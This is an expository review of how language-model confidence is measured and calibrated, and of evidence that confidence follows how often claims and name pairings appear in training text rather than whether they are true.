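# Internal confidence in language models: training frequency versus truth

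## What does it mean for a language model to be confident?

A language model's *internal confidence* is how certain it is of an answer, as measured from the probabilities it computes, repeated samples of its answers, or the activations inside the network. Engineers use these measures to decide which answers to pass on and when a system should decline to answer. This assumes that the model is more confident when it is correct. Several lines of evidence suggest that confidence also depends partly on how often a claim, or a pairing of names, appeared in the training text, whether or not the claim is true. If so, a model can be more confident in a common falsehood than in a rarely stated truth.

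Text reaches a model as tokens, which are word-pieces of roughly three or four characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one; *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* defines a language model as exactly this mapping. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability may sit on "Paris". To write an answer, the program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. The probabilities come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, they minimise the negative log-likelihood

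$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that, in expectation, this loss reaches its minimum only when a model recovers the true conditional distribution of the data. "True" there means faithful to the data, whatever the data assert. Most models in public use have also gone through further training on instructions and human ratings, which shifts the probabilities again.

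### Reading confidence from probabilities, samples and hidden states

The most direct measure is the probability of the answer itself. For an answer $s$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, it is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. In practice researchers add the logarithms, which is equivalent. The product shrinks as the sequence gets longer (ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35), so most studies average instead. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, take the plain mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.73 here. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$,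 which is 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say that averaging over length has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

The same arithmetic works on text that the model did not write. A researcher obtains a *teacher-forced probability* by feeding in a finished sentence and recording, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that follows. In *Confidence Cartography*, Sanchez (2026) does this in a single pass and then compares two versions of a claim, such as "Berenstain Bears" (the real name of a series of children's books) and the common misremembering "Berenstein Bears". The method suits questions about truth and falsehood because the researcher chooses both sentences. But every other difference between them, in style, spelling or word order, also affects the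 score.

A third approach has the model grade an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability of the "True" option as the confidence, which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding examples improved them, as did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes this method, which uses the token's probability, from a variant that asks the question repeatedly and counts how often the model answers "True". Both scores depend on how well the model handles the instruction to judge the answer, which *Truth in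 Contrast* (2026) notes can vary with the prompt and with post-training.

Token probabilities mix up wording and meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" divide the probability among them although they are one answer. Sampling gets around part of this. A researcher puts the same question $n$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and reports the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, $f^*/n$. *Semantic entropy*, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues tested, first groups the samples by meaning: two answers belong together if each logically implies the other. It then computes the spread over the groups,

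$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, normalised so that the groups add up to 1. Where a provider hides the probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for them.

If seven of ten samples mean Paris and three mean Lyon, agreement is 0.7 and semantic entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.61. If the other three samples instead name three different cities, agreement stays at 0.7 but the entropy rises to 0.94. When all ten samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, even if that meaning is wrong.

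A *probe* uses a model's internal state instead of its output. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. The probe is a small classifier, often just $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on questions whose answers are already marked right or wrong. This requires both labelled examples and access to the hidden states, and it doesn't establish whether the probe detects truth or just familiarity.

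### Confidence stated in words

A model's *stated confidence*, the certainty it reports in words or as a number, is easy to obtain but is a poor substitute for the probability it assigns to its answer. Asking for it requires no special access, whereas *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that many closed models do not expose the token probabilities that other measures need. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the probability of the chosen option on eight classification tasks. When both measures were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, they correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions, the level that matters for catching errors, the average correlation was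 0.135. In instruction-tuned models, both measures tend to be near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Older models gave similar results. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 on single questions.

Stated confidence still carries some information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated and probability-based confidence in four models. The stated ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer, even after the probabilities were taken into account. In one of the four models, Gemma 3 27B, linear probes on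 the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Both measures seem to capture part of a richer internal signal. These results don't establish that the internal number is the correct one, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to treat it as ground truth.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, and *Truth in Contrast* asks for both: it should be calibrated, and it should discriminate. A model is *calibrated* if, among answers held with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which one sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

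$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right (0.80) and 22 of the 40 are right (0.55), the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

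Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two errors have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that errors tend to have higher confidence than correct answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports values of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence in four model families, which expressed more certainty about fabrications than about correct answers.

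A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence scores are useless for finding its errors. Poor calibration is easier to repair when the scores do separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly calibrated after training on human feedback, and that flattening their probability distributions by one fixed amount largely fixed this.

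The internal measures also differ in how well they distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2 generation, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a probe.

Both statistics are averages over a set of questions, so they can hide a particular kind of mistake. If a model gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.9 and 900 are right, its calibration is perfect, but the 100 errors could still include every popular misconception in the set.

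### Four meanings of "frequency"

"Frequent in the training text" is as loose a phrase as "confident". *String frequency* is how often an exact wording occurs. *Entity popularity* is how widely people write about a person, place or work. *Co-occurrence* is how often two names appear in the same document. The number of people who hold a belief is a fact about a population, and it may not show up in what that population writes.

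Different kinds of training frequency can easily favor different answers. A model that has not learned who directed a film might name a famous director, whose name is common in the training data, or the film's producer, whose name often appears near the film's title. String counts can also mislead, because a myth's count includes the sentences that debunk it.

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can count how often something appears in it. Most developers don't publish it, so researchers use proxies. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by its sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both names. The two measures can diverge widely. Among questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly, film directors had a median of 28 sitelinks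 and shared a median of 9 documents with the film. Basketball players' birthplaces had a median of 132 sitelinks but shared a median of only 3 documents with the player. To measure how widespread beliefs are, Sanchez used a 2022 YouGov survey about things people commonly misremember. The survey measures its respondents' beliefs, and its link to any model's training text remains an assumption.

### Why truth and frequency are hard to separate

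True claims are usually also the common ones. Far more people write that Paris is the capital of France than that Lyon is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) even describes the "truth" that earlier studies found inside models as consistency with the majority of the training examples. In the film questions of *Popular but Wrong*, the directors that GPT-3.5 named correctly shared a median of 9 documents with the film, compared with 2 for those it named wrongly. A detector that only counted shared documents would therefore have some success at telling right answers from wrong ones.

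| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Paris is the capital of France. | The protein STARD10 transfers lipids. |
| **False** | Darth Vader says "Luke, I am your father." (The line is "No, I am your father.") | The protein STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway. |

Both statements about STARD10 come from examples given by Farquhar and colleagues, where the false one was an answer from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. Confidence should be high for the Paris statement and low for the mTOR claim whether it tracks truth or frequency. It should be higher for the lipid fact than for the misquoted film line if it tracks truth, and lower if it tracks frequency. A benchmark of ordinary trivia contains few common falsehoods or rarely stated truths, so a high AUROC on it is compatible with both explanations.

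Of the two informative cells, popular falsehoods provide the better test. A low score for the lipid fact may only mean that the model never learned it, in which case even a measure that tracked the model's knowledge perfectly would give a low score. Popular falsehoods are especially useful when the model gives the correct version if asked directly, because missing knowledge then can't explain its confidence in the wrong one.

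## Why would predicting text tie confidence to frequency?

The link comes from the pretraining loss, and a single context is enough to derive it. Suppose the words "The share of the brain that people use is" occur $N$ times in the training text, and a continuation $v$ follows them $n_v$ times. Its share is then $q(v) = n_v/N$. If the model gives that continuation probability $p(v)$, the average loss at this point in the text is

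$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}}_{D(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the continuations in the text and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $p$ differs from $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for each continuation equals that continuation's share in the text.

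Suppose that "ten percent", a well-known myth, follows these words 97 times in 100 and "nearly all of it" follows 3 times (the numbers are invented, and each continuation counts as one token). A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.97 has an average loss of 0.13, the lowest possible. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. A model that gives the true continuation 0.97 has a loss of 3.40, about 25 times the minimum, and training would raise the myth's probability again.

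The training loss adds up the prediction losses over the whole text, so each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The share of those occurrences followed by a given continuation sets the probability that training pushes the model towards, and the number of occurrences determines how much the total loss depends on reaching it. A sentence that appears once has a share of 1 in its own exact context, so a model that memorised everything would be certain of it. Actual models fit rare contexts less closely, because a poor fit there adds almost nothing to the total loss.

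No real model reaches the minimum loss, but calibration to the text requires much less. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) take all the responses that the model gives a probability above some threshold and multiply those probabilities by a common factor. If the group's total probability under the model is higher or lower than in the text, some factor other than 1 lowers the loss. Any model flexible enough to make this simple correction should learn to make it during training.

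In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from strings to meanings. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, summed over all its wordings, and such answers are right only 60% of the time, then lowering the probability of all those wordings together reduces the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. Their argument depends on the fairly weak assumption that pretraining finds these adjustments. It also requires the model to have some estimate, before it writes the first token, of which answer it will give.

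### Calibrated to the text, not to the world

The derivation establishes calibration about text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the calibrated event as "this token comes next", not "this assertion is true". No term in the loss refers to anything outside the training text. A model can match every token frequency and still give a false statement a high probability.

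*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that the two kinds of calibration would coincide only if the text consisted entirely of faithful reports, with each kind of event appearing as often as it happens. The paper uses a survey of American adults to show how far opinion can be from that. About 80% say that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they are not sure. A model that reproduced this distribution would assert a flat Earth in about one answer in ten, even though the evidence for a round Earth does not depend on how many people doubt it.

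A model's habits with particular words distort its probabilities even when the prompt supplies the odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models situations whose descriptions determine the right probabilities, such as a fair coin flip. The best models of the time were poorly calibrated, and the identity, order and frequency of the words all affected the probabilities they gave.

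Confidence can still be a useful guide to truth. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how many agreed in meaning. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Answers were checked against correct ones, so the models were calibrated to truth as well as to text.

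The two findings are consistent if the training text's answers to ordinary questions are mostly right. The theory requires the test questions and their answers to resemble a reasonably large part of the training data. A test set built around questions that many people get wrong, such as TruthfulQA, breaks this condition because its reference answers differ by design from the usual continuations. A model that is well calibrated on trivia may still be poorly calibrated on such a test.

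Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one trained further on example answers, with the same kind of loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version tuned afterwards with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was not. Across the instruction-tuned models in the study, the usual fault was overconfidence. Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect this when developers train a system to give the best single answer. If the text gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, choosing the first every time scores better than choosing it 60% of the time, so the model's probability for it moves towards 1. If the more common answer is a myth, this training raises the model's confidence in the myth, unless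 the feedback has taught it the correction.

### A myth and an obscure fact

Entropy-based error detection can now go wrong in a simple way. Take a base model that matches the brain example exactly, with 0.97 on the myth and 0.03 on the truth. In nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, the entropy of its answers is

$$-(0.97\ln 0.97 + 0.03\ln 0.03) \approx 0.13.$$

Then ask it an obscure question, for instance which year a minor treaty took effect. The right year has probability 0.3 and seven wrong years have 0.1 each, so that the right one is still the model's top answer:

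$$-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 7\times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.97.$$

A detector that flags every answer above 1 nat passes the myth and flags the correct year. Any threshold low enough to flag the myth also flags the year. The probability of the top answer ranks the two in the same order, with 0.97 for the myth and 0.3 for the year. Agreement between samples does no better, because ten samples all give the myth about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$).

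The model's low confidence in the treaty date is reasonable. If it gives many such answers at 0.3 and about 30% of them are right, users should check them. The problem is the confidence of 0.97, which would normally mean that 97 in 100 such answers are correct but here means only that 97 in 100 texts agree.

### Why raw counts are not enough

The derivation ties a model's confidence to how often a continuation follows a given context, not to how often it appears overall. Suppose a page says, "Contrary to popular belief, people do not use only ten percent of their brains." A simple count would add one to the total for "use only ten percent of their brains". Training on the sentence instead makes those words more probable after "Contrary to popular belief, people do not". In a perfect learner, this would not affect the answer to a direct question about the brain. Real models share parameters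 across contexts, so the sentence may also make the myth somewhat more probable as an answer.

Older systems that did rely on counts show the problem. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes Knext, a program that collected general claims from books, news and blogs. It extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may have come from sources that were wrong or fanciful, and others from sentences that denied the claim. Treated as probabilities, the counts would imply a 28% chance that the Sun circles the Earth.

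Models also generalise across wordings. The network compresses the context into a list of numbers, $h$, and scores each candidate token $v$ by the inner product $\langle h, u_v\rangle$ with that token's list, $u_v$. Contexts with similar continuations end up with similar $h$, so what a model learns from one context also applies to contexts that never occurred in training, as Aboulalaâ points out. Confidence in a claim can therefore depend on all its paraphrases and on related claims, not just on the count of one exact sentence. The same transfer can give a high probability to false sentences that nobody wrote, if they resemble common ones.

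Bananas can help test whether a model follows word counts or generalises. "Green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google Books, and RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, ranked green first when asked for the color of most bananas. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) put such questions to larger models for 521 objects and compared the answers with people's judgments. For objects with one typical color, picking the color that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model, shown five worked examples, reached 82.3%. As Google's PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

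This rules out the simplest version of the frequency account, in which the model reproduces how often words appear next to each other, but not frequency in a wider sense. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the typical color, and that writers may seldom put unusual colors next to a word like "most", which the study's prompt contained. A model sensitive to such contexts would give the right color for bananas while still following patterns in its training text.

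The bananas are an example of *reporting bias*, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers leave out what readers already know and dwell on what is unusual or important. In about a trillion words of web text, Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Knext extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times, but "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled.

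*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found the same distortion in color terms, with text being a worse guide to an object's color when the object has one typical color than when it has several or none. Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that language models overcome reporting bias only to some extent. For models trained on captioned images, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) presents scaling trends suggesting that more data or larger models alone will not fix the reasoning failures it attributes to this bias, though it notes that such trends can break at much larger scales.

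Reporting bias probably makes popular falsehoods harder to dislodge. People use nearly all of their brains, but hardly anyone has a reason to write that down except to correct the myth that they don't. The myth is surprising, and people repeat surprising things. Gordon and Van Durme also cite an evaluation of 480 claims extracted by Knext, in which judges rated claims found two or more times as more acceptable than claims found only once. More than two occurrences made little further difference. The study concerned an extraction program, but it suggests that the first few mentions of a claim may carry most of the information about whether it is sound.

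Frequency isn't the only influence on which answer a model leans towards. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on right and wrong answers that were equally frequent. When the errors were random, larger models leaned modestly towards the right answers.

### Errors on facts seen once

The best-known theorem in this area also connects errors to training frequency, but it is about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of private individuals. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible ones, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help. They assume that the training text contains no errors, though it may contain "I don't know", and that there is only one way to write each fact.

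Let the *singleton rate*, $sr$, be the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Then, with probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$err \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers available for question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at a single threshold. If 20% of a hundred million birthday examples are singletons, the second and third terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

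The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample occur exactly once, the sample probably missed many more, and the share of the sample made up of these items estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. A model has no information about the birthday of a person who never appeared in its training text. It could avoid error by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match a text in which people do state birthdays, so a model calibrated to that text has to guess.

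Nearly the same number is also an upper limit. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is at most about $sr$ when $N$ is large. Within this model of the problem, then, facts seen repeatedly need not cause errors at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which contains the original version of the theorem, also concludes that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that tend to appear more than once.

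The theorem assumes error-free training text, so it does not cover popular falsehoods, although it is sometimes taken as a general account of why models say false things. Kalai and colleagues describe errors learned from faulty text as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyze them formally. They note only that faulty data should raise error rates and that post-training removes some common misconceptions.

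The errors it does predict also give a detector a quite different signal. A base model with no idea of someone's birthday should spread its probability over 365 dates, for an entropy of about 5.9 nats, compared with 0.13 for the brain myth. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Repeated sampling immediately exposes a guess like that, but it would expose a myth only if the samples disagreed.

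### Uninformative, or highest where the model is wrong?

If a model's confidence in a claim follows the claim's share of the text, confidence carries information about truth wherever the text does. The derivation therefore doesn't imply that confidence carries no information about truth, in which case a detector based on it would have an AUROC of 0.5. The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues show that confidence is informative for ordinary questions.

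When most of the text on a question is wrong, the model becomes more confident in the falsehood as the text becomes more one-sided. The stronger claim that confidence is highest exactly where the model is wrong therefore follows for these questions, but the derivation does not support it for all questions, which would require an AUROC below 0.5.

Confidence can be a useful guide on average and still fail at its highest values. For example, a model might answer 100 questions. It gets 75 well-known facts right, with confidence 0.95. On 20 obscure ones it has confidence 0.3 and gets 6 right. On the other five it repeats myths, with confidence 0.97. The AUROC over all 100 is 0.71, which is respectable for a detector of this kind, but a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.96 would accept only the five myths.

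## How closely does confidence follow popularity in factual questions?

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues compared confidence with popularity on about 26,000 questions. When a model named the wrong director or singer, it tended to be more confident if that person's name often appeared alongside the film or song. They found no such link when the model gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player.

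### Films, songs and birthplaces

Ni and colleagues asked six models who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed each of 2,157 songs, and in which city each of 13,309 basketball players was born. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). Each model always chose the most probable next token, and the researchers measured its confidence as the mean probability of the answer's tokens.

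Each answer then had three popularity scores: the number of sitelinks for the film, song or player in the question, the number for the person or city the model named, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both (co-occurrence). These scores tend to rise together, since a famous film usually has a famous director and many pages that name both. To separate them, Ni and colleagues used partial correlations. They converted all values to ranks, used regression to predict confidence and one popularity score from the other two scores, and correlated what the regressions left unexplained. A positive result for co-occurrence means that, among films and directors of similar fame, the model tends to be more confident when more documents mention both.

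Across all answers, the coefficients for co-occurrence ranged from 0.17 to 0.60 on films and from 0.36 to 0.61 on songs. These figures mix right and wrong answers. Right answers have more shared documents and higher confidence, so any model whose confidence partly tracks correctness would show some of this correlation. For Qwen2.5 32B on films, the coefficient drops from 0.60 overall to 0.25 among right answers and 0.23 among wrong ones. Wrong answers alone are the better test, because their confidence can't come from being correct.

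| Link between co-occurrence and confidence, wrong answers only | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.267 | 0.458 | −0.102 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.179 | 0.140 | −0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.221 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.219 | 0.253 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.229 | 0.237 | not reported |

The coefficient of 0.656 is large. When squared, it corresponds to 43% of the leftover variation in ranks, compared with about 5% for a more typical coefficient of 0.22. The two highest figures, for films and songs, are also based on the fewest errors. GPT-3.5 got only 828 film questions and 436 song questions wrong in the data that Ni and colleagues analysed.

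The popularity of the answer is less consistently correlated with confidence. For wrong answers naming a director, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.31 in the five open models but −0.11 in GPT-3.5. For wrong answers naming a performer, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.21.

The link with co-occurrence was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models, and Ni and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't solve the problem. But the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one on both films (44% against 47%) and songs (19% against 25%), so the comparison provides little evidence about models that know much more.

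GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces rarely appeared in the same documents as the player, with a median of just one shared document. The model also repeated the same places often, so only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors. Confidence in wrong birthplaces rose with the player's fame, with a correlation of about 0.16 in each of the three models with reported results. When a model falls back on a big city, its answer may reflect a frequency that none of the three scores measures, such as how often texts about basketball players give that city as a birthplace.

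### Are the wrong answers more popular than the right ones?

Ni and colleagues summarise the errors by saying that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, or more often associated with the subject of the question. Their tables support this for birthplaces, but much less clearly for films and songs. These are the medians for the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong:

| | Sitelinks, model's answer | Sitelinks, correct answer | Shared documents, model's answer | Shared documents, correct answer |
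|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 5 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| Songs | 39 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Birthplaces | 186 | 75 | 1 | 1 |

When GPT-3.5 got a director wrong, it usually named someone much more obscure than the real one. In the open models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 48% to 64% of errors about directors and 44% to 60% of errors about performers. If a model picked wrong names at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular, so these shares are not far from chance. Only for birthplaces, where the wrong answer was more popular in 69% to 79% of errors, did the models clearly favour famous answers.

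Wrong answers don't usually co-occur with the subject more often than the correct answer does, either. In 5% to 10% of the open models' errors about film directors, the wrong name shared more documents with the film than the correct name did. The share was 9% to 16% for songs and 33% to 47% for birthplaces. Models do sometimes name a film's producer instead of its director, but this is not the usual kind of mistake.

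Confidence and popularity can be positively correlated among errors even when the truth has the most support in the text. Suppose a film shares nine documents with its director, three with its screenwriter and none with an unrelated director. A model might name the screenwriter with more confidence than the unrelated director, which would produce such a correlation. The film and song results show that models are more confident in errors that have some support, but not that a popular error typically overrides a less popular truth.

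In four of the five open models, the median wrong director shared no Wikipedia document with the film. Much of the correlation must therefore come from the difference between names that share no documents with the film and names that share a few. Ni and colleagues also entered a zero, at least in their calibration tests, whenever they couldn't find a name in Wikidata or Wikipedia. If models tend to be unsure when they invent or misspell names, some of the correlation may reflect whether a name exists rather than how often it occurs.

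Co-occurrence also provides information about correctness that confidence does not. In the most confident quarter of the open models' film answers, right answers appeared with the film in an average of 16 more documents than wrong ones did. Ni and colleagues could therefore use co-occurrence to correct the confidence scores.

### Shares and direction matter as well as counts

The pretraining loss implies that models learn how often an answer follows a context. If so, an answer's share of what people write about a subject should matter as well as the raw count. Ni and colleagues found this for accuracy. They grouped questions by how many documents mention both the subject and the correct answer, then compared well-known subjects with obscure ones within each group. Models were more accurate on the obscure subjects, for which the same number of shared documents is a larger share of the text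 about the subject.

An earlier study by Ni and colleagues (2024) shows that accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. They asked two GPT-3.5 models to name a celebrity's mother or father, then gave the parent's name and asked for the celebrity. The two names co-occur equally often whichever way the question is asked, but the chat model got 58% of the parents right and only 13% of the celebrities.

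Its confidence also fell. With a separate cut-off for each set of questions, the model counted as uncertain on 39% of the parent questions and 93% of the child questions. Ni and colleagues conclude that models' confidence is more reliable on less common questions, since it matched correctness in 88% of the child answers and 77% of the parent answers. But only 13% of the child answers were correct, so labelling all of them uncertain would score 87%. The model's confidence was usually low when its answer was wrong, but it did little to pick out the right answers.

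### Counts from the training text itself

Other researchers have counted in published training text instead of Wikipedia. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used the Pythia models, which range from 13 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the collection of about 207 billion tokens on which they were trained. The researchers looked for phrases in each question that were close in meaning to phrases in the answer. They then estimated how strongly the text links the two:

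$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{\text{documents containing both}}{\text{occurrences of the phrase}}.$$

They correlated this share with the teacher-forced probability of the correct answer. Of the four kinds of task, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for exam questions that mix knowledge with reasoning, and insignificant for translation. Trivia was also the only task where the correlation grew with model size, which agrees with the Qwen2.5 results. But because the correlation covers only correct answers, it can't be used to distinguish a model that assigns high probability to claims because they are common from one that has learned common facts better.

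The effect of frequency may appear only in models that are large enough and have trained for long enough. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, reports that after 65,000 training steps (45% of the way through), models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were more accurate on questions whose terms were more common in the training text. There was no such correlation earlier in training, and smaller models largely lacked it throughout.

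Counts of exact wording are much less informative. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data for every sequence of one to five tokens in a set of questions and answers. On open trivia questions, the frequency of the question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model's log-probability did better on every dataset, which suggests that it reflects more than how often strings appeared in training.

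One reason is that even short sequences of words are often absent from the training text. In one question set, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences never occurred in it, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". The models must have answered by generalising from other wordings. Exact counts also miss near-copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break can hide a sentence from the search, so these counts are a minimum. For the OLMo 2 models, the public index also omits the short final stage of pretraining.

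### How frequency affects the way a model stores a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that co-occurrence is also related to how simply a model encodes a fact. For each relation they studied, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, they tested whether a single linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, could turn the model's hidden state for the subject ($s$, for Miles Davis) into the hidden state from which it produces the object ($o$, for trumpet). They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples. Then they used the formula to edit the Miles Davis state to try to make the model name another musician's instrument, and recorded how often the edit worked.

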